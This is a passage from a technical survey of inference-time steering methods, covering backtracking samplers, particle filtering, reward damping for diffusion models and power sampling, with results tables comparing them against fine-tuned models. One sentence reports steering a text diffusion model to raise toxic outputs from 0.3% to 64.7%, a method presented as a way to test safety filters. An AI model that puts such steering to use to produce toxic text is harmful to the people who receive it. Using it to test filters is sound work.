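| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

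Always choosing the option with the highest value gives correct texts but little variety. VGB produces texts that are both correct and varied, but it takes 23 times as many steps as token-by-token steering. Adding momentum makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction and cuts the number of steps by a factor of five.

Backtracking also helped well before the end of the text. In one test with token-by-token steering, the first mistake often came at position 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17, and the estimated value dropped soon after.

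A further test used 12 unusual prefixes and the true final rewards, and compared where the samplers placed opening brackets. VGB reduced the error from 0.39 to 0.25 on average across the prefixes, but adding momentum removed this advantage. VGB took an average of 416 steps per text, compared with 604 for rejection sampling on whole texts. Rejection sampling gives the exact distribution and needs no value network, so VGB has little advantage over it at this length, and the case for using VGB depends on longer texts.

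The test closest to practical use had Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a 500-million-parameter language model, write a test case for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Responses were 32 tokens long, and 50,000 sampled responses provided the training data for the value network. With true rewards at the end, both samplers produced only valid test cases, so the comparison concerned their distribution. Standard errors are in brackets:

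| Measure | Token-by-token steering | VGB |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the distribution of list lengths | 92.2 (6.6) | 69.8 (8.0) |
| Error in the distribution of object types | 0.014 (0.003) | 0.017 (0.002) |
| Share of distinct test cases | 0.370 (0.004) | 0.374 (0.003) |

Only the list lengths show a difference clearly larger than the noise. In a separate accuracy test on this task, VGB did better when the value network used the average of Qwen's internal states over the whole response, but this advantage disappeared when the network used only the state at the last token.

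VGB can also help without a trained value network. Rohatgi and colleagues asked the same model for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks every token that contains an "e", which in one example led the model to write "hamburgars". For VGB, they set ĥ to α^k for a prefix without an "e" and with k tokens left to generate, where α is a rough guess at the chance that each new token avoids the letter. With α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those produced by blocking tokens, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

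### Keeping several candidates instead

Another way to recover from mistakes is to develop many partial texts in parallel. Beam search does this, always keeping the candidates with the highest values, but it can fail even when the values are exact. Suppose a base model writes 40 random bits. Texts that start with 1 get a reward of 2⁻¹⁹. Texts that start with 0 get a reward of 1 if their last 20 bits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after an initial 1 is twice that after an initial 0, so beam search discards every text starting with 0, even with half a million candidates, and gets 2⁻¹⁹. Sampling texts in proportion to base probability times reward gets at least 1/3 on average.

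Particle filtering, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, instead repeatedly resamples its candidates at random in proportion to their weights, so promising ones are copied and poor ones tend to be dropped. Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether this could match VGB's guarantees. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which particle filtering with estimated values has guaranteed accuracy with a finite number of value evaluations. It also proposes improvements to the algorithm and proves a limit that applies to every particle filtering method.

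*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends backtracking to models that reveal the positions of a text in any order. Each order gives a tree like VGB's, and the new walk runs on a graph that averages over these trees. As with VGB, the walk's long-run distribution among complete texts is exact, and the proof that it settles quickly requires every value estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true value.

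## How value errors distort steered diffusion samples

In a diffusion model, an error in the value function becomes an error in the drift, so every denoising step can push the sample too hard, too weakly or in the wrong direction. Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate how this error affects finished samples when a sampler differentiates the logarithm of a plug-in estimate. Steering overshoots towards high reward within a cluster of similar outputs, and it may fail to move any probability between distant clusters. They call this overshoot reward hacking, although it occurs even when the reward is correct and the sampled completions come from exactly the right distribution.

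### Overshooting within a cluster

Let the base model's output be Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and let the reward be r(x) = −(x − a)², which is highest at a. The tilted distribution is also Gaussian. With q = s²/β, its mean lies a fraction 2q/(1 + 2q) of the way from m to a, and its variance is s²/(1 + 2q).

When a deterministic sampler uses guidance computed for the memoryless schedule and draws one completion at each step, the logarithm and exponential in the value estimate cancel, so the guidance is the gradient of that completion's reward, divided by β. This guidance is noisy, but the noise averages out as the steps get smaller. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, under regularity conditions, the path converges to one that follows the average guidance. This average is the gradient of E[r | x]/β, so the Jensen gap remains however small the steps are. Takakura and colleagues deliberately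 use the same gradient in their Steepest Guidance method.

The output is still Gaussian, with variance s²·exp(−2q). Its mean moves a fraction √(πq)·exp(−q)·erfi(√q) of the way to a, where erfi(z) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to z. The table gives variances as a share of s²:

| q = s²/β | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, one sample | Variance, exact | Variance, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
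| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.200 | 0.018 |

Once q exceeds about 0.854, the mean passes the point of highest reward. The variance shrinks exponentially in q, whereas under exact tilting it falls only as 1/(1 + 2q).

One-sample guidance pushes too hard early in sampling because it values each state as if the base model would finish without further guidance. Let x̂ be the predicted clean output at a noisy state, and s_t² the variance of the clean output given that state. Exact guidance is proportional to (a − x̂)/(β + 2s_t²), and one-sample guidance to (a − x̂)/β. Early in sampling, s_t² is large because much of the output is still undecided, and later steps can supply part of the push. With q = 1, the first one-sample push is three times as strong as the exact one.

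Steering can still be better than doing nothing. When s² = β = 1 and a is two standard deviations from m, the average reward is −5 for the base model, −0.78 for the tilted distribution and −0.16 for one-sample steering. The steered samples have a higher average reward than the tilted distribution, which maximizes the objective J, but their KL divergence from the base model is too large. Their J is 1.16 below the maximum, compared with 3.12 below for the base model.

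### Why more samples help slowly

With k completions, the guidance weights each one by its exponentiated reward. In the Gaussian case, each completion is x̂ plus s_t times a standard normal draw, and the weighting can favour completions that land near a. But a weighted average of the k normal draws cannot exceed the largest draw, whose expected value is at most √(2 log k). Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to prove that, from the same starting noise, k-sample and one-sample steering end at most a constant times √(log k) apart.

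To match the exact guidance, the weighted average has to reach 2s_t·|x̂ − a|/(β + 2s_t²). With s_t² = β = 1, this requires at least 8 samples if a is three units from x̂, about 3,000 if it is six units away, and about 66 million if it is nine units away. A few samples may therefore be enough when the reward favors a small change, but for a large change the plug-in estimate converges too slowly to be practical.

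Two other changes to the sampler fail to remove the error. A milder noise schedule partly offsets the overshoot, because the initial-value bias described earlier moves the mean too little. But with q = 1, the schedule that gives the correct variance moves the mean only 0.50 of the way to a, instead of 0.67. Flow map reward guidance replaces the random completion with the endpoint that the deterministic sampler would reach. Its mean never passes a, but with s² = β = 1 it reduces the variance to 0.2% of the base model's.

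### Damping the guidance

Since one-sample guidance has β where it should have β + 2s_t², one can correct it by using a larger penalty strength early in sampling:

β_t = β + 2s_t², with s_t² = s²(1 − t)² / ( (1 − t)² + t²s² ).

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. With s² = β = 1, the guidance starts at a third of its usual strength and rises to half at the midpoint and full strength at the end. With damping, one completion per step gives exactly the tilted distribution if the base output is Gaussian with equal variance in all directions and the reward is the quadratic one. Weakening the guidance by a constant factor doesn't achieve this. If the factor gives the right variance for q = 1, the mean moves 0.77 of the way to a instead of the correct 0.67.

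Images have no single variance s², so in practice the user tunes s. Dandapanthula and Boffi tested damping on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. When they rewarded blueness, undamped steering washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped steering kept the fur orange and turned the sweater and background blue. When they rewarded brightness in one corner relative to the rest of the picture, undamped steering removed a welder that damped steering kept.

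These pictures suggest that damping brings samples closer to the tilted distribution, but they don't establish it, because there were only four per setting and nobody can compute that distribution for FLUX.1. Unlike the theory, the implementation rescales each gradient to unit length and applies guidance at only five steps, so the guidance no longer gets stronger with distance from the target.

### Failing to choose between clusters

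Suppose half of the base model's outputs are near +5 and half near −5, and positive outputs earn a reward of 1 and negative ones 0. Exact tilting makes the output positive with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.2. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that plug-in steering leaves this probability at 0.5 for any finite number of samples, and in their simulation it was 0.502.

The reward is flat on both sides of zero. A small change in the noisy state moves each sampled completion slightly, but almost never across zero, so the estimate has zero gradient almost everywhere. As the number of samples grows, the estimate converges to h, whose gradient is not zero, but the estimate's own gradient remains zero almost everywhere. The failure therefore comes from differentiating through the samples. DOIT uses only reward values, so it can detect the difference between the two sides if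 it draws more than one completion.

Plug-in steering fails only partially when the reward is smooth. When the reward was a bump centred at +3, steering shifted samples towards the positive cluster. In a two-dimensional test, the base model spread its outputs evenly over the filled squares of a checkerboard, and a smooth reward favoured one area. The total variance of the samples should have been 0.46, but it was 1.93 with one completion per step and 1.40 with eight, because too many samples stayed in distant squares. Plug-in steering can give too little variety within a cluster and too much across clusters.

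Best-of-N can select the better cluster when the gradient fails to. If N independent runs each reach the positive cluster half the time, keeping the one with the highest reward gives a positive output with probability 1 − 2^(−N), or 0.996 for N = 8. This probability doesn't depend on β, so N has to be chosen to match the intended tilt. With β = 1, the correct probability is 0.73, which is close to the 0.75 from two runs and far below the 0.996 from eight.

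Selection also did most of the work in a harder FLUX.1 test. The prompt asked for a diner with a neon sign containing the word "ECLIPSE", and the reward came from a vision-language model that judged whether the word was readable. The table gives that model's average probability of "yes", based on 20 images per method:

| Sampler | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
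| Base model | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 | 7–15 |
| Steered, one sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 | 11–23 |
| Steered, eight samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 | 37–76 |
| Steered with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 | 11–23 |

Undamped steering with one sample lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping improved single images, but with 16 images to choose from, the differences between methods were within statistical error. The best of two unsteered images scored 0.857, which was higher than the score of a single image steered with eight samples, and took less time.

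### What a small squared error guarantees

The Gaussian results describe one estimator. A more general bound comes from Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*. They assume that r/β always lies between −B and B, and that the sampler multiplies the base model's step probabilities by exp(V̂/β), using an estimate V̂ within the same range, and rescales them exactly. The error in the probability of any event is then at most

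(e^(2B)/2) · √( Σ_t E_p[ (V̂ − V)²/β² ] ),

where the sum runs over the steps and E_p averages over states that the base model visits.

As in Chang and colleagues' bound, the exponential factor appears because steering moves samples away from the states that the base model usually visits. Exact steering can visit a state up to e^(2B) times as often as the base model does. Within a step, tilting can also increase the weight of a next state whose value is badly estimated by a factor of up to e^(2B). The proof multiplies these two factors, which gives e^(4B) in the bound on the KL divergence, and taking the square root reduces this to e^(2B).

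For a reward between 0 and 1, centred on zero, B is 1/(2β). The table shows how accurate the values must be for the bound to guarantee an output error of at most 0.1 over 50 steps:

| β | e^(2B)/2 | Largest allowed typical error in V/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 3.69 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 11,013 | 0.0000013 |

A better proof might lower these requirements, but it can't remove the exponential dependence. Suppose B = 5 and the first denoising step decides whether the output falls in a region that the base model reaches with probability e^(−10), about one in 22,000. Outputs in the region have r/β = 5, and all others have −5. The tilted distribution puts half of its probability in the region. An estimate that assigns −5 everywhere at this step has a root-mean-square error of only 0.067, but a sampler using it almost never enters the region. Correct values at later steps can't help,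 because the first step has already determined whether the output falls in the region.

The reverse error occurs when every output has r/β = −5 but the estimate wrongly assigns +5 to the rare region. The tilted distribution equals the base distribution, so the error is 0.067 under both, yet the sampler puts half of its outputs in the rare region. This example shows how the bound is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' finding that a small squared error isn't enough for a sampler that cannot check the final rewards. For a fixed B and number of steps, a sufficiently small squared error is enough, but the required accuracy can become impossible to reach as texts get longer or β gets smaller.

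The bound also covers only samplers that compare values, but most diffusion samplers follow gradients. In the example with clusters at +5 and −5, the guidance from the gradient of the plug-in estimate of h stays at zero even though the estimate's squared error goes to zero as samples are added. Gradient guidance requires controlling the error in ∇log h, and Chang and colleagues designed the regression penalty described earlier to do this.

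### Resampling a population of particles

Particle filtering, described earlier for text, can also run K diffusion samples, called particles, through the denoising steps together. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering. Each round has three operations:

1. Move every particle one denoising step, using any convenient proposal rule τ.
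2. Give each particle the weight G·p(x′ | x)/τ(x′ | x), where x and x′ are its old and new states, p is the base model's step probability and G is a score called a potential.
3. Draw K particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

The user can choose any potentials whose product along each path equals exp(r/β) for the finished output. One choice is G = ĥ(x′)/ĥ(x) at each step, with ĥ(x) as the potential for the starting noise and the true reward weight replacing ĥ at the end. The intermediate estimates then cancel in the product. The samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, as *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) states for flow models. Value errors therefore affect how many particles are needed, but not the distribution the samples converge to. The potential at the start also reweights the starting noise, which removes the initial-value bias.

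This guarantee is stronger than the one from drawing more candidates at each step of a single path. D-DOIT, the method of Wu and colleagues, picks among possible next states of one partial sequence, and the rescaling at each step leaves a factor that depends on the path. Particle methods select across paths, so their weights track this factor. They also use the true final reward to correct earlier value estimates, as the backtracking sampler for text does.

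In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the proposal rule is already steered. For diffusion models, the twisted diffusion sampler moves particles along a reward gradient and uses the ratio p/τ to correct for this steering. *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the correction is needed because a process with an added reward gradient generally doesn't follow the intended sequence of tilted distributions. In principle, the weights can undo the overshoot of plug-in guidance. But if guidance makes the particles cluster too tightly, few of them reach the outer parts of the target distribution, and those few receive very large weights.

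Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic outputs, which developers can use to test safety filters. With eight particles, the share of toxic outputs rose from 0.3% to 64.7%. Eight independent samples would include a toxic one only about 2.4% of the time, so resampling during generation made a large difference.

Results are much worse if the intermediate values are uninformative. In *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion*, Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026) built a masked diffusion process whose conditional probabilities they could compute exactly. Its sequences imitate biological design problems. Some pairs of neighbouring symbols are forbidden, and the reward depends on which short patterns, or motifs, the sequence contains. They scored partial sequences by completing them in two ways. One sampled all the missing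 symbols jointly, and the other sampled each symbol independently in a single pass, the shortcut that D-DOIT also uses.

Filling in missing symbols independently often produces invalid sequences. If ten pairs of missing symbols must each be aa or bb, with equal probability, independent sampling gets all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. When the reward gives no information about invalid sequences, scores based on these completions are a poor guide to which particles are promising. With 16 particles and sequences of 128 symbols, steering with such scores did about as well as best-of-16, or worse. Filling in the symbols jointly made steering effective, but with a trained model it requires many more network passes.

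Independent completions also worked well when the reward gave invalid sequences credit for the motifs they contained. Christie and colleagues suggest that this explains successes such as the toxicity result, because one offensive word can identify a text as toxic even if its grammar is broken. Laboratory experiments rarely give such partial credit, because an invalid molecule may produce no measurement.

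Even a good particle system runs the model K times and may produce samples that are near-copies of one another. Madhow and colleagues found that resampling more often raised rewards in a language task but reduced the number of distinct four-word sequences. When a user needs only one answer to a prompt, Madhow and colleagues count the whole system's computation toward that answer.

### Rejecting individual steps

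Stepwise rejection sampling, described earlier for blocks of text, corrects one path at a time. In a diffusion model, it accepts each proposed next state with probability exp(V̂/β − B). This reproduces the estimated step probabilities exactly, but B must be at least as large as the highest V̂/β of any state in the process. If all the available next states have V̂/β near −3 and B is 5, the sampler accepts only about one draw in 3,000, even though the draws are nearly equally good.

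Learnable Chernoff Baselines replace B with a learned function of the current state. Madhow and colleagues train this baseline so that the next state's V̂/β exceeds it with probability at most δ, which the user sets. The method is named after the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability of unusually large values and determines how high the baseline must be. The sampler accepts with probability exp(V̂/β − baseline), capped at 1. With a baseline of −2.5 in the example above, it accepts about 61% of draws. The cap introduces a small error, because next states above the baseline appear less often than they should. Madhow and colleagues bound this error and the number of draws under assumptions about how often values exceed the baseline.

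One experiment used two Gaussian clusters centred at −5 and +5, with only 5% of the probability in the first. The reward was 1 for outputs below −7, which the base model produces about once in 1,000 samples. Stepwise rejection with a constant B took 69 times as much computation as an unsteered run, and the learned baseline reduced this to 5.5 times with nearly the same output distribution. Both methods produced distributions visibly different from the true tilted distribution because they used the same inaccurate values, and the baseline limits only sampling error. Running a slightly less strict version three times and keeping the best output brought the samples close to the target, with about ten times the computation of an unsteered run.

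On the language model LLaDA-8B, the task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C:

| Sampler | Perfect stories (%) | Computation per story, base model = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.0 | 1.00 |
| Best of 2 | 74.6 | 2.00 |
| Stepwise rejection, β = 0.1 | 83.2 | 12.60 |
| Learned baseline, β = 0.1 | 81.8 | 1.59 |

The learned baseline needs a value network and some extra training for each penalty strength, which the last column doesn't include. Its advantage was smaller on prompts that the value network hadn't seen. On these prompts, with β = 0.45, the baseline raised a standardised reward by 0.50 for 1.75 times the base computation, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 for twice the base computation.

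Madhow and colleagues also compared their method with particle resampling on the story task. They measured how closely each method's rewards matched those from stepwise rejection, and the learned baseline was closer for every number of particles. They describe both methods as aiming at the distribution that stepwise rejection produces. However, their particles converge to the base distribution tilted by the final value estimate alone, because of the product condition on potentials. This is the correct target if that estimate equals the reward. Stepwise rejection also keeps the errors from every earlier value. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from particle resampling correcting value errors that the other two methods share.

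## Experiments that compare steered frozen models with fine-tuned ones

A direct test of the equality would apply steering and fine-tuning to the same base model, with the same reward and penalty strength β, and compare the output distributions. Most published experiments test only whether a frozen model with extra computation can score as well as a trained one. They rarely measure the KL divergence from the base model, so a higher score may just mean that one method moved further from that model.

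### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no outside reward at all. They sample from the power distribution, which gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y)^α, with α > 1. This is the base model tilted by its own log-probability. With r(y) = log p(y),

p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β),

so α = 1 + 1/β, and their setting of α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The method improves accuracy only if the base model tends to give correct responses higher probability than wrong ones.

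The h-function has a simple form here. Write z for the rest of the text after a prefix s. Then

h(s) = p(s)^(α−1) · ζ(s), with ζ(s) = E_p[ p(z | s)^(α−1) ],

and exact steering produces the token v with probability proportional to p(v | s)^α · ζ(s·v). Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive this formula. Without ζ, it is ordinary low-temperature sampling, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales. Low-temperature sampling therefore makes the mistake described earlier for prefix rewards: it scores a prefix as though the text ended there.

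In Ji and colleagues' example, a model asked for 2 + 2 begins with a plan 40% of the time and guesses 60% of the time. A plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a guess 55%. With α = 4, the model begins with a plan only 16% of the time under low-temperature sampling, because guessing is the more probable first step. Under the power distribution it begins with a plan 55% of the time, because a plan has one very probable ending while a guess splits its probability between two. The model answers correctly 71% of the time without either method, 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution.

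Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm picks a random position in the text, regenerates everything after that position, and accepts or rejects the new version based on both versions' probabilities under p^α and under the proposal distribution. They build the response in 16 blocks and attempt ten such revisions after each block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

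The fine-tuned models in the comparison were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training rewarded correct answers to MATH training problems. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, power sampling raised MATH500 accuracy from 49.6% to 74.8%, while GRPO reached 78.5%. On HumanEval, a programming test outside GRPO's training, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%.

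The comparison makes the sampler look better than it is, for two reasons. Low temperature alone reaches 69.0% on MATH500, so 19 of the 25 points gained need no estimate of the future. One of the GRPO baselines is also weak. Training Phi-3.5-mini raised its MATH500 accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.6% and cut its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, compared with 73.2% on HumanEval for power sampling.

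### Cheaper power samplers

Three later methods require less computation. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly by taking the eight most probable candidates, sampling eight continuations of each, and averaging p(z | s)^(α−1) over those continuations. Dividing one estimate by a sum of others introduces bias, so they combine estimates that each leave out one continuation. This reduces the bias from order 1/M to order 1/M² for M continuations. On the slowest test, their sampler took 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Metropolis–Hastings.

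*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses a particle method instead. Each particle is a partial text sampled at low temperature, and at every token the sampler multiplies the particle's weight by Σ p(v | s)^α. This factor is close to 1 where the model is confident and smaller where it is uncertain, so resampling favours texts on which the model stays confident. On the two Qwen2.5 models, the particle method took about 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis–Hastings took 18 to 28 times as long. The particles run in parallel on one processor, so the method's total computation is larger than its running time suggests.

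*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps Metropolis–Hastings but revises only blocks where the model is uncertain about some token, and restarts just before the uncertain places. This made the sampler up to 12.6 times faster. For each test, the paper reports the best accuracy from four threshold settings, which slightly favours its method.

The table shows published accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

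| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, temperature ¼ | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, estimated ζ | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Power sampling, particles | 76.1 | 64.0 | 33.3 |
| Power sampling, entropy-guided | 75.8 | 62.2 | 42.4 |
| Majority vote over 16 samples | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
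| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The figures come from several papers, and the code scores in particular may not be comparable. Karan and Du report a HumanEval score of 32.9% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B base model, while Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0%, which is higher than the 56.1% Karan and Du report for the model after GRPO training.

None of these studies matches the samplers and GRPO on computation, KL divergence or reward. The rewards differ because GRPO learned from correct answers, while the samplers only follow likelihood. The results show that likelihood is a useful stand-in for correctness on these tests, but the studies don't test whether steering and fine-tuning reach the same distribution.

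Simpler uses of the same computation are also competitive. A majority vote over 16 samples had the highest MATH500 score in the table, above GRPO. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that a form of best-of-N often matched or beat the particle sampler. On GPQA with a Qwen base model, best-of-N scored 32.2% and the particle sampler scored 28.0%.

That paper also comes closest to testing the equality, because it uses reinforcement learning to train a model towards the same power distribution that the particle sampler targets. The trained model approximated the distribution more accurately than the samplers did, and it showed pathological behaviour that they avoided only because they had not converged. The power distribution may therefore be a worse target than the samplers' scores suggest.

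The best exponent also varies between questions. The log-odds of a correct answer change with α at a rate equal to the difference in average log-probability between correct and incorrect responses. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, raising α makes a correct answer less likely. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates this difference from how well the model's confidence tracks agreement among its answers, and sets α separately for each question.

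Power samplers keep more variety than GRPO. Ji and colleagues drew eight responses to each of 100 MATH500 problems and found duplicate answers 62.5% of the time with their sampler and 83.3% with GRPO. More accurate models repeat the correct answer more often, but a three-point difference in accuracy is too small to explain a 21-point gap in duplicates.

### Which tokens carry the gain from reinforcement learning

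Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with the frozen model on 120 problems from AIME, a high-school competition well above the level of MATH500. All methods could write up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | Greedy decoding | Sampling, temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | GRPO |
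|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Across three base models, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling on MATH500. This gain is far smaller than in Karan and Du's tests, partly because the baseline here uses temperature 0.6 instead of 1. On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain over greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

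The sampler, rather than the power distribution, may have caused this failure. Zhang and colleagues used the same 160 revisions per response as Karan and Du, but for texts almost three times as long. More revisions might have brought the outputs closer to p^α, though the repetition suggests that closer outputs would not necessarily be more accurate.

They then measured how much of GRPO's improvement depends on a few tokens. Their decoder, RL-REPLACE, runs the base model and the tuned model on the same text. It samples from the base model when both models rank the same next token first, and otherwise writes the tuned model's top token. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions, yet accuracy on the 120 problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the tuned model. RL-REPLACE therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

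This fits the theory, in which the log-ratio between the two models acts as a value correction. As in the gambler example, the correction is large only where one step strongly affects the outcome. A few tokens taken from the tuned model can also change the rest of the response. RL-REPLACE responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the tuned model's 6,504 and almost double the base model's 3,248.

Despite the 4% figure, the correction may be nonzero at the other 96% of positions, because two models can rank the same token first but give it different probabilities. RL-REPLACE also picks the tuned model's top token where exact steering would reweight the token probabilities, so its outputs don't follow the tilted distribution.

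Finding the important positions is much easier than choosing the right token there. Ranking positions by the base model's uncertainty places one where the two models differ strongly above an ordinary one about 95% of the time. But revising only such positions with power sampling left accuracy at 9.8%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues started every response with "Alright", the tuned model's usual opening, which alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's most likely token at each later disagreement raised it to 14.7%, while using the tuned model's raised it to 18.4%. Forcing the word "Wait" after certain patterns, to imitate how the tuned model checks its work, lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

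RL-REPLACE also solved more problems when it had many attempts. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems that each method solved at least once, from a separate and larger run:

| Attempts | Base model | GRPO | RL-REPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 41.7 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 54.7 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 67.5 |

With 256 attempts, RL-REPLACE's lead over the tuned model is statistically clear, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Randomly choosing one model for each response, in proportions that match RL-REPLACE's accuracy on one attempt, solved only 61.5% of problems. Mixing the models within a response therefore keeps useful variety that mixing whole responses does not.

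The table compares the methods at equal numbers of attempts, but not at equal computation or KL divergence. RL-REPLACE runs two models for every token, so 128 of its attempts take roughly as much computation as 256 from the tuned model. Their success rates are then almost equal, at 61.0% and 61.4%. The base model runs alone and writes responses half as long, so it can make nearly four attempts with the computation RL-REPLACE uses for one. It reaches 61.6% after 256 attempts, while RL-REPLACE reaches 54.7% after 64. Zhang and colleagues present RL-REPLACE as a diagnostic tool. It can't replace training because it needs the trained model at every step.

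### Steering only some tokens, or all of them in the same way

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate value network to score candidate tokens. They apply it only where the base model is uncertain, meaning that the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Across Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, steering between 20% and 80% of tokens usually gave the highest rewards. Steering every token was no better and sometimes worse.

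With exact values, skipping corrections could only move the outputs away from the tilted distribution. But skipping them has little effect where the base model is confident. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the exact correction can multiply that probability by at most 1/0.99, and can lower it much only if a rare alternative has a far higher h. An imperfect value network adds an error at each of these positions, and skipping the correction avoids that error.

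Hu and colleagues' network is not an exact value estimate. Its training requires only that the scores along a response average to the response's reward, and many different functions satisfy that condition. On a test of helpfulness, it still guided Qwen3-1.7B to a mean reward of 5.53, compared with 3.13 for a network trained to predict the reward from every prefix.

Steering 20% to 40% of tokens let Qwen3 base models match or beat their officially fine-tuned versions on most tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Steered Llama 3 base models matched their fine-tuned versions on safety but fell short on helpfulness and honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the base models' weaker fluency.

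These results favour steering more than a matched comparison would. The reward model that judged the outputs is from the same series as the one that labelled the value network's training data, whereas the official fine-tuned models were trained with other data and objectives. Hu and colleagues matched computation when comparing steering with search methods such as best-of-N, and steering 20% of tokens performed as well as best-of-8 with about a quarter of the computation. They did not match computation or KL divergence when comparing steering with the fine-tuned models, which need no second network.

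Making a fixed change to a model's internal activations achieves much less than fine-tuning. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) compute the average difference between a model's activations on correct and incorrect solutions. Adding such a vector at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base during generation moved average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 18.74% to 18.86%. Fine-tuning with GRPO raised it to 25.47%.

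The vector is the same at every token, while the exact correction depends on the text so far. Later layers can respond to a constant shift differently in different contexts, but evidently not in the way the model learned to through GRPO. However, the test is weak evidence against activation steering in general, because Zeng and colleagues built the vectors to diversify training samples and did not tune them for accuracy at generation time. The vectors did help when used as intended, and GRPO with shifted training samples reached 30.34% without any shift at test time. The frozen and trained models were evaluated on the same tests, but the study did not equalise training computation or KL divergence.

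### Image models

For images, Singhal and colleagues compared their particle method, Feynman–Kac steering, with fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. One was fine-tuned with DPO, which trains on image pairs ranked by people, and another with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method. With only two particles, the steered base model followed prompts more faithfully than either on GenEval. Smaller steered models also beat larger fine-tuned ones with less sampling computation.

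This is a strong result for steering, because two particles take only about twice the denoising work of one sample. However, the test is not matched, because DPO's ranked pairs and the particles' reward model provide different training signals, and the methods are not compared at the same KL divergence. The prompt-fidelity score also doesn't measure how much variety each method keeps.

*HyperAlign* (2026) provides figures on variety. It trains a hypernetwork, a network whose output adjusts another network's weights, to adapt the image generator to the current prompt and noisy image. This puts it between the two approaches: the adjustment depends on the state, as in steering, but comes from training. The paper generated 50 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and with versions fine-tuned by two reinforcement-learning methods, DanceGRPO and MixGRPO:

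| Model | Similarity between images (DINO) | Perceptual difference between images (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.746 | 0.538 |
| HyperAlign | 0.751 | 0.497 |
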